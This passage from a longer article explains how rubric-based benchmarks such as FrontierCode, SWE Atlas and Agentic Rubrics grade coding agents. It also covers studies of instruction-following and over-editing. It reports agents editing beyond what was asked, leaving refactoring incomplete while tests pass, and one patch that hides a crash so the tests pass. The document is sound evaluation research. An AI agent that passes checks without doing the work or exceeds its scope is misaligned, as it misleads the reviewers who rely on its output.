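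Cognition has also become warier of the human-written changes. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Reviews often found subtle edge cases that the merged code mishandled, and in one task an automated audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. A rubric writer who copied the merged change would therefore sometimes have copied its bugs, which fits METR's finding that merged patches are an imperfect standard.

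### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Lu and colleagues also claim, based on their analysis of agents' trajectories, that FrontierCode misjudges far fewer patches than its rivals. In one place they write that its rate of false positives, meaning bad patches that pass, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. In another they write that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", which would also count good patches that fail and cover more than one rival. A benchmark could easily satisfy one claim without the other, since a strict rubric tends to let through fewer bad patches but reject more good ones.

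Pro is also a weak standard of comparison because OpenAI found broken tasks in it. And before anyone can count errors, someone has to decide which patches are truly good. If Cognition's researchers judged the patches by the same ideas of quality that went into the rubrics, that would partly explain a low error rate.

Lu and colleagues conclude that FrontierCode gives the most accurate available ranking of models. Even if the 81% figure is right, it doesn't establish this, because a ranking's accuracy also depends on the number of tasks and how much scores vary between runs. The quality-control process is a better reason to trust the benchmark.

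### SWE Atlas and its must-have criteria

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes 284 tasks from 18 open-source repositories, covering three kinds of work. Experienced software engineers wrote new problem statements and rubrics for all the tasks. Every criterion is a yes-or-no question for a model grader. The engineers labelled some types of criteria as must-haves, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every must-have and passes the automatic checks. The other criteria give extra information about quality but don't affect the score.

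| Kind of work | Tasks | Average criteria | Must-have types | Types that don't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 124 | 10.5 | Completeness of the answer, faults to avoid | None |
| Writing tests | 90 | 17.1 | Coverage of the gaps in testing | Where the tests go, project conventions, local conventions |
| Refactoring | 70 | 17.4 | Maintainability, removal of leftovers, faults to avoid | Updated documentation |

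So the scoring leaves out much of what people usually mean by style. An agent can put its tests in the wrong folder and ignore the project's helper functions without failing. This probably makes the scores more reliable, since reviewers are more likely to agree about whether a test for an edge case exists than about where it belongs. But a pass on test writing doesn't show that a maintainer would accept the tests.

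The automatic check for test writing is similar to FrontierCode's but stricter. The software runs the agent's tests on the working code, where they must pass, then replaces the code under test with a stub, a stand-in that does nothing, and the tests must fail. The agent also submits a list of the tests it added, and a model checks that the list is accurate. A test that merely calls the function is less likely to pass this check than to pass FrontierCode's, because the stub can still be called. But almost any test that checks the function's result will fail on the stub, so graders need the rubric to tell whether the agent also considered empty inputs or error conditions.

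One question task shows what the all-items rule does to partial work. SimpleLogin is a service that gives people alias email addresses, and the agent has to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user. A full answer needs three observations from running the program:

- The database allows two contacts to share a reply address, and the code takes whichever it finds first.
- Over several replies, the same address leads to different contacts and in the end to a different user.
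- When no contact matches, the message bounces in a particular way.

GPT-5.4 started the application's database, created two contacts with the same address, sent four replies and recorded where each one went. It demonstrated the first two points exactly, but it never tried an address with no match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but tested only one reply, and met 67% of the criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the code without running it, and met 33%. All three failed the task, so under this rule GPT-5.4's careful experiment, which had already explained the misrouted mail, gets the same result as an answer written without running anything.

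### Removing criteria that ask too much

A bad must-have criterion can make a task impossible. The engineers first had to supply a reference solution that passed all the checks, and a separate team reviewed every task. Three more experts then independently audited each one. Raghavendra and colleagues removed any criterion that at least two of these experts marked as invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive, meaning it demanded more than the task justified.

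The two-vote rule is a compromise between removing flawed criteria and keeping sound ones. If each expert independently notices a given flaw 70% of the time, at least two of the three will notice it 78% of the time, so about one flawed criterion in five survives. Requiring only one objection would remove 97% of flawed criteria, but also many sound ones that a single expert disliked.

FrontierCode looked for the same fault by writing an alternative solution and checking whether it failed. This gives firmer evidence than an opinion, but only about the alternatives the author thought of. Three fresh readers may notice a problem the author can't see. The two methods would work well together, but neither benchmark's published process includes both in full.

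### Why refactoring scores are so low

No model passed half of the tasks. The table shows four of the results, averaged over three attempts at each task. The harness is in brackets.

| Model (harness) | All tasks | Passed all three attempts | Questions | Tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 43.5% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 41.9% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
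| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 25.2% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| GLM 5 (mini-SWE-agent) | 24.0% | 11.6% | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.2% |

The scores are for the leading models of spring 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

Raghavendra and colleagues point out that success on all three attempts is much rarer than success on one. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.5% of single attempts and passed all three on 29.2% of tasks. That is still far above the 8% expected if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, so the model handles some tasks dependably and fails others almost every time. The published error margin of 3.3 points is therefore too small, because it treats three attempts at one task as independent evidence. If attempts at the same task always had the same result, the margin would be about 5.8 points, and the true margin lies between the two.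 GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.7 is too small to mean anything on either figure.

The gap between test and rubric pass rates is widest on the refactoring tasks. Eight models ran in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. Each passed the tests on 60–80% of the refactoring tasks, but only 10–39% of the tasks when the must-have criteria also counted. Pass rates on the rubric alone were roughly 15 to 40 points below those on the tests, compared with a gap of about 10 to 15 points for test writing.

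Tests are a weak check on refactoring because the code is supposed to behave as it did before. They can confirm that nothing broke and that the new functions exist. Suppose a project has the same date-handling code in three files, and the task is to move it into one shared function. An agent could write the shared function, use it in one file and leave the old copies in the other two. Every test would pass, but the project would still have three copies of the code to maintain.

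Criteria for maintainability and for cleanup separated strong models from weak ones. Maintainability criteria check whether the agent actually removed the duplication or moved the code as asked, and cleanup criteria check whether it removed leftovers such as old definitions and unused imports. Even the best models often left the structural work unfinished. The models' main weakness in writing tests was missing edge cases. They followed project-wide conventions better than local ones, such as reusing the helper functions in the module they were testing.

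The result is persuasive because of the content of the failed criteria. An agent that leaves the duplicates in place hasn't done the refactoring, whatever one thinks about style. The gap alone doesn't prove that the rubric measures the right thing, because any long list of extra requirements would lower the pass rate.

The harness affects the results too. Opus 4.7 scored 38.6% on refactoring in mini-SWE-agent, ten points lower than in Claude Code, but it scored almost five points higher on test writing. With 70 and 90 tasks, some of this difference is chance. FrontierCode also runs different models in different harnesses, so a difference of a few points on either leaderboard may not be due to the model.

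### Comparing the two scoring rules

Write $s_i$ for the mark on criterion $i$, as before, $B$ for FrontierCode's blockers, and $M$ for SWE Atlas's must-haves together with its automatic checks. A product of marks is 1 if they are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The scores are then

$$S_{\text{FrontierCode}} = \Big(\prod_{i \in B} s_i\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{Atlas}} = \prod_{i \in M} s_i .$$

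FrontierCode's rule, unlike SWE Atlas's, distinguishes a barely acceptable patch from an excellent one. The two rules would be the same if FrontierCode's maintainers made every criterion a blocker. In the parser example, Patch A scores 0.8 with one blocker and 0 if all four criteria are must-haves.

Multiplying marks exaggerates small differences between models. Suppose one model meets each criterion 97% of the time and another 93%. A weighted average would put them four points apart. If a model passes a task only by meeting all 12 must-haves, and failures are independent, the two models pass 69% and 42% of tasks. In practice failures cluster on hard tasks, so the effect is smaller, but it helps explain why models' scores on these benchmarks are spread out. An agent can also meet most criteria and still get a low score.

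Grading errors multiply in the same way. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a patch meets, it will reject about 21% of perfect patches when there are 12 must-haves. A benchmark that requires every must-have to be met therefore needs either few of them or a very accurate grader. FrontierCode can reduce this risk by using programs to check many of its blockers. SWE Atlas's question tasks have no automatic checks, and all of their criteria are must-haves.

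### What expert rubrics cost

Maintainers spent more than 40 hours writing each of FrontierCode's first 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, their time would cost about $600,000, or $4,000 per task, not counting the reviewers. One of Gerek and colleagues' model-written rubrics cost 25 cents, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference, because the 40 hours also went into the task description, the tests and the reference solution. SWE Atlas needed an author, a quality-control team and three expert auditors for each task.

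The work also has to be repeated. Cognition replaced FrontierCode's original tasks on its leaderboard in under five months, and the maintainers again spent more than 40 hours on each new one. Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that they stay out of models' training data and remain useful for longer. Raghavendra and colleagues published SWE Atlas's tasks, harness and grader instructions. They found no clear sign that the agents they tested had memorised the refactoring or test-writing solutions, but developers can train later models on the published tasks. Publication also lets anyone read SWE Atlas's criteria and object to them, whereas outsiders can debate only one FrontierCode blocker in this much detail, the one about `LOG_WARNING()`.

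## How do graders check that an agent did what was asked and no more?

An agent can ignore something the user asked for, and it can also change code that the user wanted left alone. Code rubrics have separate criteria for these faults, some for adherence to instructions and others for scope. Adherence is usually easier to grade because most instructions are written down. To grade scope, someone has to decide how large a change the task needed.

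### Where instructions come from

The user's request is only one source of instructions. Many projects also keep standing rules for agents, about testing or architecture for example, in a file called AGENTS.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that an agent keeps the file's contents in its prompt throughout a session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found instructions for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. Projects also have conventions that contributors learn by reading the code, such as which helper functions to reuse.

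FrontierCode's jsonschema task has instructions from all of these sources. The last row of the table is the maintainer's `LOG_WARNING()` blocker. The other criteria show how a rubric writer could turn the published instructions into checks.

| Source | Instruction | Possible criterion | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Always print warnings, whatever the `--verbose` setting | The warning appears with and without `--verbose` | A test |
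| Request | Use the new function for every warning | No warning bypasses the function | A text search, plus a model for unusual cases |
| Project guidelines | Leave the code correctly formatted | Running `make` changes no files | A command |
| Project guidelines | Register new tests in `test/CMakeLists.txt` | The new tests appear in that file | A program |
| Unwritten convention | Treat a long warning as one message | The whole message goes through a single call | A model grader |

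A program can check some instructions if they are worded precisely. "Keep functions simple" calls for judgment, but a lint tool can check "at most four branches per function". Unwritten conventions are harder to check automatically and easier to apply unfairly. An agent can follow them only if the existing code has enough examples to infer them from, so the rubric's writer should be able to point to those examples.

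Standing files go out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that in 23% of the 356 repositories checked, these files referred to code that had since changed or disappeared. A rubric writer who copied every rule from such a file could require an agent to use a function that no longer exists.

Graders can learn little from tests about whether an agent followed instruction files such as AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents generally followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring as a result, but the share of tasks they solved did not change significantly.

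### How many instructions agents follow

In *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that a program can check. They started with more than 800 rules from a Python lint tool, added some about documentation, and cut the list to 30. Typical instructions limit line length or require a particular documentation format. The researchers attached five instructions to each of 1,140 practical programming problems and 1,055 contest problems, and tested 31 models.

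Claude 4 Opus did best on the practical problems when it received all the instructions at once. It followed a single instruction 89% of the time and all five 47% of the time. If it had followed each of the five 89% of the time, with independent failures, it would have followed all five 55% of the time, so additional instructions seem to make each one harder to follow. On the contest problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of following all five, at 41%. These rates are low partly because Zhong and colleagues removed instructions that a smaller model followed more than 90% of the time. The models also date from 2025.

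Adding instructions made the models' code less likely to be correct, and a grader that checked only whether the models followed the instructions would miss this. With five instructions in one prompt, the average pass rate on the practical problems fell by 5.8% of its original value. When the instructions came one at a time, models followed more of them, but the pass rate fell by 9.3%.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for a link with human preference. They used ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one, and which has more than 800,000 votes on coding. For each model, they combined its pass rate $F$ and its rate of following a single instruction $I$ into one score,

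$$\alpha I + (1-\alpha)F,$$

and looked for the weight $\alpha$ that best matched the ratings. On the practical problems, the best weight was 0.4 when they correlated the scores themselves and 0.7 when they correlated only the models' rankings. In the rankings, instruction-following alone correlated with preference more strongly than the pass rate alone, by over 0.1. On the contest problems, the pass rate was the better predictor.

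This is weak evidence that people value obedience to instructions. A mixture with a freely chosen weight can't fit worse than either component alone, because $\alpha$ can be 0 or 1. The comparison has at most 31 data points, one per model, and the voters were not judging these instructions. A model that follows lint rules well may also do other things well that voters like.

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in whole repositories, with rules spread across the user's messages, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), project files and other places. Its 217 tasks have 7,098 yes-or-no checks, about 33 per task. To produce the checks, an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times, GPT-5.1 proposed checks from the records of those attempts, and people reviewed the combined lists. Three model graders then applied the checks to the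 whole trajectory of the agent being tested.

The eight models met 80–86% of the checks on average, but they met every check on only 10–28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures. Much of the gap between the two measures comes from requiring every item on a long list, as with SWE Atlas's must-haves. This requirement also magnifies any grading errors.

Most models followed instructions less reliably as runs got longer, though Opus 4.5 did not decline. Many violations were easy to correct. When Ding and colleagues told four models which checks they had failed and had them try again, the share of tasks that passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

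They also built 32 tasks with deliberate contradictions. In this small sample, every model usually followed the user's request when it contradicted a project file, in 67–96% of cases. Models also usually followed the system prompt over project files, but they split when the request contradicted the system prompt. If a user asks for something that AGENTS.md forbids, a criterion copied from the file will penalise the agent for doing what the user wanted, so rubric writers have to decide beforehand which source takes priority.

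### FrontierCode's scope checks, applied to one fix

Lu and colleagues use three types of scope check. File rules list the files that a patch may change, must not change or must delete. Size rules limit the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. Locality checks use a model to judge whether the edits are the right kind and stay in the right part of a file, such as one function.

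Suppose a date parser mishandles leap years, and the fix adds five lines and deletes one inside the function `parse_date()` in `parser.py`. A second agent makes the same fix but also does two other things:

- It runs a formatting tool on `report.py`, which replaces 180 lines with 180 equivalent ones.
- It renames a helper function elsewhere in `parser.py`, replacing five lines: the definition and four calls.

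Both patches pass the tests. The last two columns of the table show whether each check would catch that extra change on its own.

| Check | Six-line fix | Reformatted file | Renamed helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only `parser.py` and test files may change | Passes | Caught | Missed |
| At most 40 changed lines | Passes (6) | Caught (360 more) | Missed (10 more) |
| At most 20 lines of net growth | Passes (4) | Missed (0 more) | Missed (0 more) |
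| At most two changed files | Passes (1) | Missed (1 more) | Missed (0 more) |
| Edits to `parser.py` stay inside `parse_date()` | Passes | Missed | Caught, if the model judges correctly |

The two-file limit is meant to leave room for a test file, but the reformatted file takes that place. The second patch still fails three of the five checks. But if the agent had only renamed the helper, the patch would have passed every check except the one that relies on a model. The rename is also the riskier change, because code elsewhere may still use the old name.

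A program can check this locality rule without a model by comparing the positions of the changed lines with the start and end of the function. A rule such as "change only how leap years are handled" does need a model.

The line limit is also flawed, because the first agent would have failed too if it had added 50 lines of good tests.

### How much agents over-edit

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know how large a change should have been. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so the smallest repair undid them and changed at most two lines. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly input checks and extra data processing. Both repairs passed the same five tests.

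If $C$ is the broken code, $M$ the model's repair and $G$ the smallest repair, the excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

Here $d$ is the number of tokens (names, symbols and other small units of code) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Across 50 model configurations, the average excess was 0.195. Asking the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced it to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found that the prompt matters. The precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro's edits fell by 40 points when the prompt didn't ask for minimal edits.

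Zhu and colleagues also had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs. In 95% of the cases with a clear majority, the developers found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. But some repairs with a large excess are valid alternative fixes rather than over-edits. These made up about 18% of the clear cases in an audit of 100 such repairs.

Agents' patches to whole repositories are also larger than human ones. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Every system's successful patches were larger on average than the developers' patches for the same tasks, and the median system changed 122% more lines. The excess was about the same for systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small (209%) as for systems without such instructions (191%). This is compatible with the prompting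 result for short functions, because Zhu and colleagues changed only the prompt, while Luo and colleagues compared systems that differed in many ways. Some teams may have added the instruction because their system's patches were already too large.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested whether the extra changes were necessary. They took 7,660 successful runs by 18 models and split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changes. They then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. The patch's necessity precision is

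$$\text{NP} = \frac{\text{blocks whose removal makes a test fail}}{\text{all blocks}}.$$

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%. Many reviewers would welcome the agents' tests, which caught 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the patched code, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. On average, 11% of the blocks of program code in an agent's patch were unnecessary, compared with about 14% for developers.

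The tests don't cover everything, so some blocks that look unnecessary are needed, and Goel and colleagues therefore treat the 11% as an upper bound. But the method can also count unnecessary blocks as necessary. Restoring the helper's old name in only one of the five places breaks the code, so every block of the rename would count as necessary even though undoing the whole rename would do no harm.

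The comparison with developers is also uncertain. In a second version of the measure, a block also counted as necessary if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch did. This changed the result from 2.3 points in the agents' favour to 4.5 points against them, but this version favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, 58% of the extra edits were program code. About a fifth of both agents' and developers' code blocks were unnecessary, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Agents were therefore not clearly worse than developers on either benchmark, but reviewers still have to read the unneeded code that agents leave. Goel and colleagues ran the SWE-bench Verified code with and without each unneeded block, and 89% of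 the blocks changed what the program did.

The study also gives a reason to be wary of size limits. Goel and colleagues tried to detect blocks outside the functions that the developer had edited, which are the edits a locality check is meant to catch. Block size was no better than chance at identifying them (AUROC 0.478), while removing the block and rerunning the tests reached an AUROC of 0.718.

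### When the task needs a larger change

Under scope limits, an agent can lose points for refactoring that the task requires. Suppose the leap-year bug comes from a helper that miscounts days, and nine other functions compensate for the error in different ways. An agent that corrects the helper also has to change those nine functions, perhaps 80 lines across five files. A six-line workaround in `parse_date()` would meet every limit in the table but leave the cause in place. Luo and colleagues' list of bad habits in patches includes both refactoring in many places when a local change would do and patching the callers instead of the root cause. Only someone who understands the code can tell which applies to a given patch.

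Automatic attempts to shrink patches can easily remove necessary code. Luo and colleagues tried three existing methods for producing smaller patches on four systems. Each system lost at least 49 solved tasks, and in the worst case SWE-agent lost 217 of its 333. When Goel and colleagues removed code that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests needed, 11% of the patches stopped solving the task.

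Even so, much of the extra size is avoidable. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to shorten patches, which reduced the patches' average excess size over the developers' patches from 242% to 4%. The number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose in almost every setting. But these experiments used bug fixes and counted a task as solved if the tests passed. Zhu and colleagues excluded refactoring. On SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks, agents often left duplicate code in place, and a tight limit on changed lines would have rewarded them for it.

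In FrontierCode, the maintainer sets the limits separately for each task. The maintainer can allow changes to all five files if they know about the nine functions, or forbid them if they know that only `parse_date()` is at fault. One fixed limit would not work even within this benchmark, because its reference solutions became much larger in version 2.0. Each task's author also writes an alternative solution, which can expose a limit that is too tight.

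This is a good answer when the maintainer can foresee the refactoring. It doesn't help if an agent finds a sound but larger solution that the maintainer never considered, and Lu and colleagues don't report how many good patches their scope limits reject. Maintainers could reduce such rejections by leaving test files out of the line count, making the line limit a non-blocker, and keeping blockers for edits that would be wrong in any solution, such as changes to an unrelated public interface.

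## How does a model write a rubric for a new task?

Experts take a long time to write rubrics, so several research groups have had models write them instead. In Agentic Rubrics, which Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI released in January 2026, an agent explores the repository and writes criteria for one task. A second model then grades any number of patches against those criteria without running the code.

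### From repository to rubric

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers reset the repository to its state before the fix. They block access to the git history, the reference patch and the hidden tests, so that the agent can't copy the answer.
2. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the issue and up to 30 turns to search the code, open files and run commands.
3. The agent writes a rubric file, giving each criterion a weight from 1 to 3.
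4. A program reads the file. If the file is missing or malformed, every patch for that task scores zero.
5. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, receives the issue, the rubric and one patch, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the weighted share of criteria met, as in the parser example.

The instructions ask for criteria on four axes.

| Axis | Criteria requested | What they check |
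|---|---|---|
| File Change | 4–8 | The patch edits the right places and little else |
| Spec Alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue asks |
| Integrity | 3–6 | The patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things widely or change dependencies |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The code should behave correctly when it runs |

Nothing runs during grading, so for the Runtime criteria GPT-5 has to work out the behaviour by reading the patch.

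GPT-5 also can't open the repository, so each criterion has to contain the context needed to check it. The instructions therefore tell the agent to "bind each item to exact paths/symbols/tokens seen in this instance". For a task about how a documentation tool displays keyboard keys, the model wrote a criterion about "the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic" when it had no access to the code. With access, it searched for "kbd" and wrote one that required a change to the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`. Naming the class and file makes the criterion easy for GPT-5 to check against the patch, but the criterion also rejects a correct fix in any other file.

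### Three criteria from one rubric

A published example from the plotting library matplotlib shows both effects. The library crashed when a user placed a small plot inside a larger one and saved the figure with tight margins. The code that positions the inset had received no renderer, the object that measures and draws things, and tried to get one from a figure that it didn't have. The agent wrote 22 criteria, including these:

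| Axis | Criterion |
|---|---|
| File Change | Inside `AnchoredLocatorBase.__call__`, copies `ax.figure` to `self.figure` before running `get_window_extent` |
| Integrity | "Maintains the public API signature of `inset_axes` without adding or removing parameters" |
| Runtime | "Preserves correct positioning and sizing of inset axes relative to the parent axes" |

One model's patch stopped the crash by returning a zero-size box whenever the renderer was missing. The patch passed every test, but the saved figure would ignore the space the inset takes up, and the inset would no longer be placed correctly. The Runtime criterion covers this fault.

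The File Change criterion is much harder to justify. Another fix could take the renderer from `ax.figure` and pass it to `get_window_extent` without setting `self.figure`. That patch would fail this criterion and at least two others that also require setting `self.figure`. The published example omits the weights, but if they were equal, the patch would score at most 19/22, or 0.86. A patch that set `self.figure` but misplaced the inset might fail only the Runtime criterion. It would then score 21/22, or 0.95, and best-of-K selection would choose it over the working fix.

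### Choosing among sixteen patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics on best-of-16 selection. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. For each task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring patch and checked whether it passed the hidden tests. Both models are small, date from 2025 and are weak by current standards. Gerek and colleagues list a system built on Claude Opus 4.5 that resolved 79.2% of the same tasks in December 2025.

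| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 as a patch classifier | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

In the patch classifier method, GPT-5 reads the issue and the patch and directly judges whether the patch is correct. In the similarity method, GPT-5 rates each candidate patch from 1 to 5 by how closely it matches Sonnet's own fix. This scoring penalises correct patches that take another approach. Generated tests must both run properly and distinguish good patches from bad ones.

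With Qwen3-32B, perfect selection would raise the solve rate 28.8 points above random choice. The rubrics gained 18.0 of those points, or about 62%, and the classifier gained about 50%. With Qwen3-Coder, the rubrics gained 56% of the possible improvement and the classifier gained 41%. Each solve rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but the comparison is more precise than that implies because the methods chose from the same patches. The rubrics led the classifier by 3.5 to 4 points across the two generators. That lead is probably real, but it could be noticeably smaller.

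Combining the rubrics with generated tests worked better than either alone, which makes sense because running code can expose a crash that a reader overlooks. Rubrics were the cheapest of the three methods that use Sonnet. Writing one and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per task on average, compared with $0.52 for generated tests and $0.74 for the similarity method.

There are two reasons for caution. Sonnet 4.5 is much stronger than either generator, so anyone who wanted working patches could have asked Sonnet to write them. The experiment shows that a strong model can grade weak models' work, but not whether it can grade work as good as its own. The tasks were also public before Sonnet's training, so Sonnet may remember the fixes even with the git history blocked. OpenAI found that several models could reproduce reference patches from this benchmark.

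The rubric scores for Qwen3-32B's patches predicted whether the patches passed the tests with an AUROC of 0.886. Most patches that passed scored between 0.85 and 1, while the scores of patches that failed varied widely and were often around 0.4 to 0.5. This AUROC appears to pool patches from all the tasks, whereas Gerek and colleagues compute theirs within each task, so the two figures aren't comparable. In almost half of the tasks, none of the 16 patches passed. Low scores on those tasks raise a pooled AUROC but don't help anyone choose a patch.

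### What the method depends on

The model that writes the rubric matters most. With Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all led to a solve rate of about 54%. Rubrics by Qwen3-Coder itself and by Meta's Code World Model led to about 45%, and rubrics by Qwen3-32B to about 43%. The rubrics by these last three models were worse than no rubric, since GPT-5 reached 50.2% as a classifier without one.

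Weaker models often failed to produce a usable rubric file. Qwen3-32B produced one for only 74.6% of tasks, compared with 97.8% for Sonnet. Without a rubric, the choice among patches is effectively random, but these failures explain little of the gap in solve rates. Assuming the tasks without a rubric were typical, the solve rate was still only about 44% on tasks where Qwen3-32B produced a usable rubric.

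Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that stronger models do better partly because they write more criteria. Sonnet averaged over 20 per task, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. But the content of the criteria seems to matter more than their number. Gemini 3 Pro did as well as Sonnet with far fewer criteria, and Gerek and colleagues, who reuse this design, found in a small comparison that roughly doubling the number of criteria left the AUROC unchanged.

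A quick way to check a rubric is to use it to grade the reference patch, which is known to pass the tests. Reference patches averaged 0.87 on Opus 4.5's rubrics and 0.82 on Sonnet's, but only 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's. This check can reveal a rubric that is too harsh, but not one that is too lax. Reference patches averaged 0.80 on Qwen3-Coder's rubrics and 0.81 on Gemini's, yet Qwen3-Coder's rubrics were much worse at picking out good patches.

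The effect of exploring the repository is less certain. When Sonnet wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the solve rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder's. Qwen3-32B's rate dropped to 36.6%, slightly below the classifier, so in its case splitting the judgement into criteria didn't help without knowledge of the code. For Qwen3-Coder, these rubrics kept most of their lead over the classifier. Raghavendra and colleagues call exploration "essential", which is too strong for a loss of 1.4 points.

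The choice of grader made little difference. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, GPT-5-mini reached 52.6%, and GPT-5 reached 54.2%, 54.3% and 55.0% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, all within the margin of error. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend paying for a strong model to write the rubric once and using a cheap one for the grading. Better-written criteria also received more stable marks. When GPT-5 graded 100 criteria from each writer five times, its marks varied on 2 of Sonnet's criteria and 9 of Qwen3-32B's.

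Smaller models can learn to write better rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 2,000 records of Sonnet exploring repositories and writing rubrics. They also trained a copy of Qwen3-32B as a patch classifier, using 4,696 patches with known test results. The trained rubric writer led to clearly better choices than the trained classifier, and it produced fewer unusable files than before training. However, the rubric method had an advantage in this comparison because it used GPT-5, a stronger model, to grade the patches, while the trained classifier judged them itself.

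### When tests pass and the rubric score is low

To see whether the rubrics catch what tests miss, Raghavendra and colleagues audited the grading on 100 tasks. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as acceptance. GPT-5, now at medium reasoning effort, labelled individual criteria as useful or not by judging them against the issue, the reference patch and the tests.

When the rubric and the tests agreed about a patch, GPT-5 labelled 78% of the criteria useful. When the tests passed but the rubric score was below 0.7, it labelled 54% of the failed criteria useful. Most often, these identified a patch that missed the root cause (17.5%) or ignored edge cases (15.1%). The other 46% were over-specified, redundant or mistaken in some other way, such as contradicting the reference patch or assuming that the agent was supposed to edit the tests.

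The researchers conclude that "when rubrics disagree with ground-truth tests, they're often right". The audit doesn't establish this, because its percentages count criteria, not patches. If one patch failed 54 sound criteria and another failed 46 bad ones, half of the rejections would be wrong. (Real rubrics are shorter, but the arithmetic is the same across many patches.) The same percentages could also arise if every rejected patch failed a mixture of sound and bad criteria, in which case all of the rejections might be right.

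The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 was reviewing its own marks, and Raghavendra and colleagues report no human check. Having the reference patch could also bias the labels. A criterion that describes the patch's method may look necessary even if other methods would work, while a sound criterion that the patch happens to fail is likely to count as a mistake. The 54% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, though the matplotlib inset shows that at least some of the complaints are real.

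### Why File Change criteria ask too much

File Change appears to be the main source of over-specified criteria, though the audit doesn't break down its labels by axis. An issue describes what the software should do but rarely where to change the code. The agent can take Spec Alignment criteria from the issue, and many Integrity criteria apply to almost any patch. For File Change, the agent has to imagine a solution and describe where its edits would go. The instructions also call for more criteria on this axis than on any other, each tied to exact names.

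Some of the published criteria show this. A task from the web framework Django concerned a property that wrongly reported whether query results were sorted, and one criterion restricted the changes to lines 1218–1230 of `query.py`. Another matplotlib task involved a figure that users couldn't save with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects. One criterion accepted a fix in either the `Figure` class or a helper class called `Grouper`, but another required a change to `figure.py`, so a patch that fixed only `Grouper` could not satisfy both.

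Scores on correct patches support the same conclusion. Raghavendra and colleagues found that File Change criteria could be stricter about where an edit goes than the human fix was. In Gerek and colleagues' version, reference patches averaged 0.750 on File Change and between 0.819 and 0.883 on the other three axes. Patches that passed the tests averaged 0.793 on File Change if they resembled the reference patch and 0.680 if they didn't. Over-editing may explain some of the lost points, but probably not those lost by the reference patches, half of which changed seven lines or fewer.

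Removing the File Change axis would also remove useful information. On its own, the axis separated passing from failing patches about as well as Spec Alignment or Runtime did, with an AUROC of 0.773. It also contains the scope checks, which tests can't replace.

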